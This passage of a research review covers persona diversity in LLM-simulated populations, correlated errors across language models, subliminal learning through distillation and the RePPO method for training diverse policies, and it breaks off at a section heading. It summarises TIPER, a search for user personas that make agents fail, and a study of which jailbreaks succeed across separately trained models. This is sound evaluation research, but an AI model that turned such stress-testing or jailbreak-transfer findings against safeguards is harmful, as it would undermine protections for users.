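Paglieri and colleagues let their persona-writing program choose the behaviours, and they improve the program through a search. Each candidate program writes 25 personas, and a language model plays each one and fills in a questionnaire about the attitudes that matter in the setting. The answers place the personas in a space, and six measures score how well they fill it, including how much of it they cover and how far apart they are. Another language model rewrites the code of promising programs, and the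 new versions go through the same test, for hundreds of rounds. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to a 27-billion-parameter model, but the finished program takes little compute to run.

The best program scored 0.82 for coverage on settings the search had never used, compared with 0.65 for a prompt that asked for diverse personas. Most of the advantage remained when other models ran the program. Different branches of the search arrived at similar changes, such as replacing childhood memories with descriptions of a person's beliefs and everyday decision rules. That agrees with the story experiment by Upravitelev and colleagues, in which personas with a particular way of judging made less correlated errors than personas with a colourful background.

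Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas with 1,000 people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire, which the search had not used either. They also tested whether the personas could find problems with two imaginary products, a meal delivery plan and a service for people moving to London. For each product, 25 personas reacted to the standard offer, and a language model sorted their complaints into types.

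| Source of the personas | Human range covered | Meal plan problems found | Relocation problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Prompt asking for diverse personas | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Personas based on US demographics | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

A fresh group of people, measured the same way, covered 91.1% of the human range, so the evolved program closed a good part of the gap but not all. These percentages aren't comparable with Xiao and colleagues', because the two studies calibrated their measures differently. Of the evolved personas, 98% stayed within the range of real people's answers, so the program didn't gain coverage by inventing impossible personas.

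The search added less in the product tests, which are closer to what an evaluator wants. The evolved personas found 3 to 5 percentage points more of the problems than the simple request for diversity, and the difference on the meal plan was within the margin of error. Both approaches turned up far more problems than names alone. Examples include a shared fridge with no room for a week of meals and a deposit due before the first salary.

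The percentages also leave out any problem that none of the personas raised. The full list of problems combines the complaints of all the personas, and one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote and played every persona. If that model never generates a particular objection, the objection isn't on the list, and every method can score well without finding it.

Answering a questionnaire is also different from acting. Paglieri and colleagues found signs that variety in answers carries over to actions. After a simulated car crash, ordinary personas stayed polite to the distracted driver who had hit them, while some evolved ones lost their temper. Özkan's results are less encouraging. When 60 characters booked a flight, 80% chose the cheapest option. Income shifted this strong default only modestly, with 32% of high-income characters and 7% of middle-income ones paying for comfort.

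### Searching for difficult counterparts

An evaluator looking for flaws may not need a population that fills the human range. A few counterparts that expose the agent's weaknesses would do. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, search for these directly. Their method, TIPER, tests agents that work with a simulated user, such as a customer with a broken phone connection, and proceeds as follows:

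1. The agent attempts a small batch of tasks while a language model plays the user with the current persona.
2. A second model reads the transcripts, looks for a behaviour that might trouble the agent, and rewrites the persona to include it.
3. Automatic checks reject personas that are unclear, tied to one particular task, or too similar to earlier ones.
4. If the new persona lowers the agent's score on the batch, it goes on to a second set of tasks. Judge models check there that the failures are the agent's fault, and not the result of a user who abandoned the goal or gave false facts.
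5. The search keeps a persona unless another one is at least as hard for the agent on every task and harder on some. It then repeats the cycle from one of the survivors.

Xie and colleagues took the persona with the lowest average score at the end of the search and tested it on a third set of tasks that the search had not used. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent, the score fell in all 12 settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 percentage points (median 16.1). They then repeated the search for six other agents in four of the settings. The score fell in all 28 combinations of agent and setting, by a median of 22.9 points. The search produced new personas for each agent, so the result shows that the method works on many agents, not that one persona lowers every agent's score.

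The fourth step is important because a bad user can make any agent fail. Humans checked 150 failures that the judges had accepted and found that 148 involved a valid task, and 143 of those contained an identifiable mistake by the agent. The integrity check also seems to help the search. Without it, GPT-5.4 dropped 10.5 points on telecom support tasks instead of 25.3, perhaps because the search wasted effort on tricks that didn't transfer to new tasks.

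The personas that made agents fail were fairly ordinary. On the customer service tasks, the most common user behaviours in failed conversations were giving little information, adding requests one at a time, and asking for a single step at a time. The agents often trusted what the user reported without checking it. It would have been hard to guess which behaviours matter. For example, a ready-made customer persona that kept going off on tangents lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.2 points on telecom tasks but raised it by 6.2 on retail tasks. In the buying example, a seller who doesn't mention delivery until asked could expose more failures than one who shouts.

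So prompting can reach behaviour that exposes real flaws a standard simulated user misses, but the behaviour depends on the model as well as the prompt. GPT-5.4 played the users during the search. When Xie and colleagues gave the same personas to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the drop on telecom tasks shrank from 25.3 points to 4.3 and 4.9 respectively, and the drop on delivery tasks shrank from 25.0 points to 12.5 and 5.8. They didn't measure how faithfully each model played the personas, so it's unclear whether the other two played them more mildly or differed in some other way. Either way, an evaluator who reuses a persona on a new model has to test it again.

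### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Both searches assume that better prompts can overcome a model's habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) doubted that this general kind of fix, which leaves the weights unchanged, would be enough. They asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of model-question pairs, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

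Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". They also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but found that most of the similarity remained, and they concluded that the fix had to come from training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of the original data, added answers from 15 newer models, and found that the two clusters don't exist. In the original answers, 90.2% used the river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% some form of weaving, and the rest formed a long tail of rarer images. The models still don't look inventive, since twenty answers drawn at random would contain about 18 rivers. But the tail matters for the remedy, because an evaluator can sample many answers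 and keep the unusual ones, which wouldn't work if the model never produced them.

Their second objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities with those between answers to unrelated questions, which are about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took pairs of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, compared with 28% to 44% of all pairs that answered the same question. So a good part of the measured similarity comes from sharing a question, and the smaller remainder may reflect repeated ideas.

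Nobody in this dispute has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also tested prompting, rewording the request in five ways for 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective wording gave the model the persona of a poet known for startling images. On average, it raised the effective rank of a single model's answers, a diversity measure related to the Vendi Score, from 17.4 to 28.9. This refutes the strong claim that only training can increase measured diversity.

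The poet persona seems to have changed the wording of the answers a great deal and their ideas somewhat less. When a language model sorted the answers by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which wasn't statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted. But the share of answers that the model couldn't sort roughly doubled, which makes both figures uncertain.

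### Models without assistant training

Some of the uniformity may come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train assistants to be helpful and consistent, which are odd qualities to want in 20 different sellers. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore propose simulating people with base models. Their argument starts from how people's utterances vary. If $c$ is a conversation so far, $u$ the next utterance and $z$ the speaker's character and state of mind, then

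$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz.$$

The conversation usually leaves open who is speaking, so $z$ could have many values and the next utterance could take many forms. A base model learns to predict text by all kinds of authors, so it should learn this whole mixture, which assistant training then narrows to one voice. To make a base model speak as a particular person, the evaluator gives it a sample of that person's conversation or a life story, and the model continues in that person's style.

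Kang and colleagues had base models with 7 to 24 billion weights, and the assistant versions of the same models, write the next turn in real conversations. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against human writing in three collections of conversations, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of texts have the same distribution. The assistant versions scored substantially lower, and their continuations were less varied.

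In a travel-planning task, assistant models playing the user expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. In one example, the user had a private list of ten wishes, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine, while the assistant model said so and immediately asked for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. This difference matters for negotiation because a seller that volunteers its position like this is easy to bargain with. TIPER had to search for users who reveal little and add requests one at a time, and base models may behave more like that by default.

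Base models also have weaknesses. They sometimes wander off the subject, and over a long conversation they can forget what the speaker they are playing wants, which is a serious fault in a seller who must remember a floor price. Xiao and colleagues excluded base models because they don't reliably follow a persona instruction. Kang and colleagues' remedy is a tandem, in which the base model drafts several replies and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and it came closer than either kind of model alone to the order in which people make requests and give information.

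Kang and colleagues also point out that both kinds of model struggle to withhold knowledge their persona should lack. A seller whose persona has never heard of a part may still price it correctly, because the answer is in the model's weights. Their tests cover only single turns in English conversations, so they don't show whether 20 sellers on one base model would bargain differently or make different mistakes.

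## Do separately trained models fail independently?

Separately trained models don't fail independently. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, although their mistakes seem to overlap less than those of personas that share one model. It is less clear how much of the overlap comes from shared faults and how much from questions that are hard for any model. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions, not from small policies trained to negotiate, so it applies only indirectly to the 20 sellers.

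### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tested the same question with human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification, which was to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed if it crashed or if its output differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

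Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, where 2.33 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

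Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those inputs. Some of the mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the second program's inputs.

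However, programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. An evaluator therefore can't predict failure correlation from a list of shared faults and has to run the agents on the same cases.

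The experiment covered one small program, and some advocates of redundant software criticized it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment, and said that it had examined only whether versions fail independently. They had concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that extra versions are useless. They also suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee modelled.

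### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked for the same pattern in data from two public leaderboards by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It then used a regression to estimate how this rate changes with the two models' traits. The last row of the table sums the regression's terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

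| | Leaderboard with 71 models | Leaderboard with 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement | 60% | 42% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On the smaller leaderboard, how similar two models' mistakes are depends much more on the models' accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. An evaluator who takes the strongest model from each of several companies may therefore choose models that make very similar mistakes. One plausible reason is that strong models rarely miss easy questions. The questions they still miss may have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and either would lead them to the same answer.

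Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the smaller leaderboard, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and models with a different kind of network did not clearly avoid it. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the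 trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity between language models distorts scoring when one judges another. A large Qwen model, for instance, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A company that has a language model grade its negotiations should therefore check how similar the grader is to the buying agent.

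### Nine judges, two votes

The most detailed measurement of a mixed group comes from Kohli, who tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. The most common of each item's 100 human labels counts as the right answer.

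| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi between judges | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of judges, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall from independent voting | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Effective number of people, out of ten | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

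Kohli calculated the shortfall by simulating judges that had the same error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. On MNLI, the simulated judges reached about 94% accuracy, compared with 72% for the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of those 51 cases, the real judges labeled the item a contradiction when most people did not.

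Choosing judges from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same company had a phi of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a phi of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. An average set of seven judges from the panel had an effective number of 2.09, so picking the best models made the panel slightly more redundant. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with an effective number of 1.94.

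Still, the judges were more independent than personas. On average, three of the nine judges were worth 1.69 independent judges. Three personas on GPT-5.5 (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert) were worth between 1.1 and 1.4 on a similar task. The two experiments used different items and models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The human figures in the last row look much better, but the comparison favours people. The right answer is whatever most people chose, so a mistake most people make counts as correct, while a mistake most models make still counts as an error. For each item, Kohli also drew the ten "people" at random from its 100 labels instead of following individuals across items, which would hide any small group of annotators who tend to err together.

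### Is it only shared difficulty?

When difficulty is measured by how much people disagree about an item, shared difficulty explains only 7% of the judges' shortfall on MNLI. Even with finer groups of items, it explains at most 34% on any of the three datasets. The judges also failed together on easy items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones.

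*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026), a working paper, seems to show the opposite. Zinner analysed past results for 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a median agreement between models, measured with CAPA, of 0.50. Zinner then used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers. After adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between models was -0.02. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small correlation of about 0.07 remained between models from different families.

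Both results can be right because they use different measures of difficulty. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 15 were not especially hard by the human measure, because they fell outside the third of items on which people disagreed most. But estimating difficulty from the nine judges' answers would place all 51 among the hardest items in the set. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the failures the judges shared, whatever caused them.

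There is also an arithmetic reason to expect a result near zero. Suppose ten equally able models answer a question and six of them fail. A difficulty estimate based on these answers gives each model a 60% chance of failing. The six that failed are then 0.4 above their expected value and the four that succeeded are 0.6 below it, and these residuals add up to zero. If the same thing happens on every question, the sum of the residuals never varies. For $m$ models whose residuals have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar{\rho}$, this means

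$$0 = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\bar{\rho}\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{\rho} = -\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

With hundreds of models, the average is close to zero whether or not they share faults. This holds less exactly in real analyses, because models differ in ability and some estimation methods relax the constraint. Still, the adjustment is much better at showing which pairs of models are unusually alike than whether models as a whole share faults. Zinner likewise warns that the result does not prove independence. The median is also based on only about 4% of the possible pairs, because most pairs had answered too few of the same questions.

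Jo and colleagues saw the same effect in language models as in their random forests. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between those models shrank to noise, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. For the full leaderboard of 72 models, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method missed the similarity.

Jo and colleagues got a clearer answer from a second leaderboard, which had 451 mostly open-weight models. The models formed two clusters that corresponded to developer and model family rather than to strengths in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that these models do share faults. In Zinner's data, by contrast, the clusters of models that failed together hardly matched the named developers, so the developer's role is still unclear.

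Averages over ordinary questions may also understate how alike models are when someone misleads them. When Zinner gave the models instructions with a severe conflict in meaning, joint failures rose 4.3-fold. The test was deliberately extreme, but a buyer who invents a rival's quote is also trying to mislead every seller in the same way. A buying agent that bluffs would profit from the sellers' joint failures whether a shared fault or a hard case caused them.

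### Shared data and shared starting weights

Separately made models may resemble each other because they learned from overlapping text, started from the same weights, or imitated the same stronger model.

Overlapping training text is the most obvious possible cause of shared errors, since most developers draw on the public web, but its effect is hard to isolate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 models estimated quantities such as those in physics puzzles. All 15 tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. Two models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. The correlation stayed at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed the shared drift towards middling numbers, and errors were not detectably more alike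 between models from the same family than between other models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. Similar training text could be the cause, but so could the wording of the questions.

A cleaner test is to train models from scratch and vary one thing at a time. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, changing only the random seed between the three. Each of these 75 base models then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. The researchers measured how often each of the resulting 150 models complied with each of 3,212 harmful requests. They then compared the models' rates on each request, correcting for sampling noise.

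| What the two models have in common | Correlation between their failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the pretraining text | 0.779 |

Changing the text made little difference once the seed had changed. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own hardware. The new model was barely more similar to the original than a model trained from a different seed. Slight differences in hardware and software were apparently enough to change how training went. So two models fail on the same requests because they share a trained base model, rather than a seed.

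The text did account for about half of the variation in overall failure rate between models. The correlations in the table measure only how similar the models' patterns of failure are, regardless of their overall rates.

Even models that shared only the method and the safety training had a correlation of 0.78, partly because some requests are easy for any model to refuse. On a subset of requests, Chang and colleagues could estimate the general difficulty of each request's parts and subtract it. The extra correlation from sharing a base model then grew from 0.21 to 0.53, so shared difficulty had been obscuring much of the difference between seeds.

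Models pretrained from different seeds still share most of their weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that on the 10% of requests where one model failed most often, a model from another seed failed only about 7% less often. But the same type of attack was the most effective against both models in only 27% of these pairs, compared with 67% of pairs built on the same base model. Twenty sellers built on one base model would therefore start out with nearly the same weaknesses. If the sellers were pretrained separately, they would still share many weaknesses, but an exploit tuned to one seller would be less likely to be the best exploit against another.

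Older language models show a smaller effect. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, on examples designed to defeat simple shortcuts. Two models gave the same answer 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 82% if they didn't. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and identified several outliers. An evaluator who draws only a few seeds could get an unrepresentative population.

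### Learning from the same teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. If one teacher wrote the practice negotiations for all 20 sellers and always cut its price when a buyer mentioned a cheaper quote, even sellers built on different base models could learn to do the same. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show how common this is. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from affecting their results, but models from different developers can still learn from the same teacher.

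The evaluator could remove visible bad habits from the practice negotiations, but subliminal learning, reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, suggests that this won't always be enough. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on what was left. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although nothing in its training data mentioned animals.

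Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when the teacher and the student had the same starting weights, or nearly the same. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let the student have weights $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes with each weight, for whatever input the student is training on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

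$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. The argument depends on $\Delta$ being small. If the two models had different starting weights, $\Delta$ would be too large for $J\Delta$ to approximate the difference in their outputs.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. They trained a small Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training with a rank-32 adapter, this rose to 50.4%, but it was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter. It also largely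 depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. Without that prompt in the test, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time.

If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning does not generally explain why models from different companies are similar. It remains a concern for a population of adapters on one base model, especially if that base model wrote the training data, because the sellers would then have both the shared starting weights and the kind of training that the effect needs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can also strengthen related traits in the student, so testing for the original trait alone might miss other traits the sellers had picked up.

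### Does mixing model families help?

Mixing model families helps a little, but it rarely beats using the best model. In the estimation experiments of *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 30 answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent answers, and 30 from different models would be worth about 1.65. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams that used only one of those models. But the researchers tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

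Letting the agents debate didn't solve the problem either, because it mainly led them to agree on an answer that was still wrong. After three rounds, copies of the same model disagreed 93% less, but their shared error had fallen by only 0.9%. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

Shared errors also weaken voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's panel, removing that judge alone made the vote more accurate.

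Evaluators can do better by choosing models based on how they behave instead of who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. If two models' answers compress much better together than apart, the answers contain similar patterns. They adjusted for the answers' length and the characters in them, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

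On every benchmark, pairs of models with less similar patterns tended to share fewer wrong answers, even among pairs of similar accuracy. The relationship was modest (average rank correlation -0.22). Once the researchers accounted for these patterns, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not tend to share fewer wrong answers. When five models voted, groups chosen for different patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random.

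These experiments measure whether a mixture answers correctly, which is a stricter standard than a test population has to meet. In the Colombian experiment, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of the ones the majority got wrong. A mixed group of sellers could likewise expose the bluff if even one did not believe the invented quote.

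## What does it take to train policies that differ?

Training policies that differ usually takes a reward that depends on what the rest of the population does. When policies share a base model and vary only in their random seed, training tends to turn them into near-copies. Researchers can counter this by rewarding policies for behaving differently from one another, or for solving cases that the others miss. A reward for different behaviour produces only the kind of difference it measures. So far, researchers have found it easier to train policies that behave differently than to train competent policies that fail on different cases.

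Hedayatian and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In October 2026 they introduced Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), which trains a population of policies together and pushes its members to differ. They tested it against both prompting and training with separate seeds, using the same base models.

### How RePPO pushes policies apart

RePPO starts from a score for the whole population. Each policy $i$ has a quality $f_i$, such as its average reward, and a list of numbers $b_i$ that describes its behaviour. For a seller, the list might contain the share of rounds in which it concedes and the share in which it mentions delivery. The researcher chooses what goes on the list. The score for $N$ policies is

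$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

The first sum adds up the policies' qualities. The second subtracts a penalty for every pair of policies, and the penalty is largest when both are good and behave alike. The constant $\ell$ sets how close two policies must be for the penalty to matter.

Suppose two sellers each have a quality of 1, one concedes in 60% of rounds and the other in 50%, and $\ell^2$ is 0.1. The penalty is $e^{-0.01/0.1} = 0.90$, so the pair scores 1.10, compared with 1 for one seller alone. If they conceded in 90% and 20% of rounds instead, the penalty would be below 0.01 and the pair would score 1.99.

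Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each action, but this score belongs to the population as a whole. Hedayatian and colleagues bridge the gap by using behaviours that add up step by step, such as concessions. Let $r(s,a)$ be the ordinary task reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $m(s,a)$ record what the action adds to each behaviour. They prove that the best small change to policy $k$, with the other policies held fixed, is the one that ordinary training would make with the reward

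$$\tilde r_k(s,a) = W_k\, r(s,a) + c_k \cdot m(s,a),$$

where

$$c_k = \sum_{i \ne k}\frac{2\sqrt{f_k f_i}}{\ell^2}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_k - b_i\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)(b_k - b_i).$$

The vector $c_k$ points away from the other policies. In the example, the seller that concedes in 60% of rounds gets a bonus for each concession and the other seller gets an equal penalty for each one, so the two policies move apart. The push is zero between exact copies, so it needs small random differences to start. It also fades once two policies are far apart.

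The other coefficient is

$$W_k = 1 - \sum_{i \ne k}\frac{h_{ki}}{2}\sqrt{f_i/f_k},$$

where $h_{ki}$ is the exponential term in the formula for $c_k$, which equals 1 when two policies behave identically. For five identical sellers, $W_k$ is $1 - 4/2 = -1$, so each would earn more reward by bargaining worse. This is the harmful incentive that Hedayatian and colleagues removed, by fixing $W_k$ at 1. When they left it in while training a simulated humanoid to run, the best policy scored only 282, compared with 8,336 without it.

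The training loop then works as follows:

1. Every policy attempts the task, and the program records its rewards and behaviour.
2. The program updates a running average of each policy's quality and behaviour.
3. For each policy, it finds the most similar other policies (usually up to eight), calculates the direction that leads away from them, and caps the strength of the push.
4. Each policy learns from its own attempts, using a standard algorithm called PPO that allows only small changes at a time. The task reward always keeps its full weight.
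5. The updated policies attempt the task again, and the cycle repeats.

When the push is set to zero, RePPO becomes ordinary training with separate seeds, so comparing RePPO with and without the push isolates the push's effect.

In four simulated walking and running tasks, behaviour was measured by how often each foot touched the ground. Populations of 32 policies that differed only by random seed had Vendi Scores (the effective number of different behaviours) between 1.04 and 1.28. With RePPO, the scores were between 1.82 and 6.38, but reward sometimes fell sharply. On one task, the average policy's reward fell by about half, from 9,125 to 4,419, although the best policy's reward fell by only 6%.

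Larger populations brought diminishing returns. With total training held fixed, 8 humanoid policies had a Vendi Score of 3.8 and 64 had 7.0. This is probably partly because two foot-contact numbers leave room for only a few clearly different gaits.

Training policies to differ sometimes uncovered a better strategy. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, every policy trained from separate seeds stayed near the sea floor. RePPO's policies spread out across different depths, and in four of five runs the best one played just below the surface. The best RePPO policies averaged 3,382 points, compared with 1,907 for the best policies from separate seeds.

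### Prompts, seeds and RePPO on the same language models

Hedayatian and colleagues trained populations of five language-model adapters to solve maths problems. They used two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-3B. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. They described the style of each solution with four numbers: how much was Python code, how often the policy checked its work, how much was mathematical notation, and how much was in lists and headings. They scored wrong solutions as neutral on all four, so that a policy couldn't become distinctive by writing nonsense in an unusual format.

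The prompted populations used the untrained base model with one of two sets of five style instructions. One set combined extremes of all four styles, while the other mostly emphasised one style per prompt. As a further test, a simple classifier used the words in a solution to predict which of the five members had written it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Population of five | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: Vendi Score | Qwen3: author identified | Granite: accuracy | Granite: Vendi Score | Granite: author identified |
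|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts combining styles | 0.27 | 1.11 | 51% | 0.16 | 1.01 | 31% |
| Prompts emphasising one style | 0.28 | 1.08 | 44% | 0.19 | 1.03 | 37% |
| Separate seeds | 0.42 | 1.04 | 41% | 0.56 | 1.03 | 53% |
| RePPO | 0.41 | 1.85 | 82% | 0.55 | 2.57 | 81% |

Separate training alone produced five policies with almost the same style. This is unsurprising because all five started from the same pretrained weights and received the same reward, and the seed changed only the adapter's starting values and the randomness in training. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, models built on one base model also failed on nearly the same requests. A company that trained 20 adapters on the same negotiations with 20 seeds could therefore pay for 20 sellers and get little more variety than one would provide.

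The comparison somewhat favours RePPO because the Vendi Score here measures the same four features that RePPO rewarded. The classifier is a fairer test because it used the words themselves, and it still identified RePPO's members far more reliably. It also identified the members trained from separate seeds at two to three times the chance rate, so those policies were not identical.

The evidence against prompting is weaker. Both models were base models, which tend to follow instructions poorly, and a large assistant model would probably do better at writing in five styles on request. The accuracy gap also comes from the maths training, which the prompted models never had. The experiment did not test an obvious hybrid, training one adapter on maths and then giving it five style prompts.

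### Did the five policies fail on different problems?

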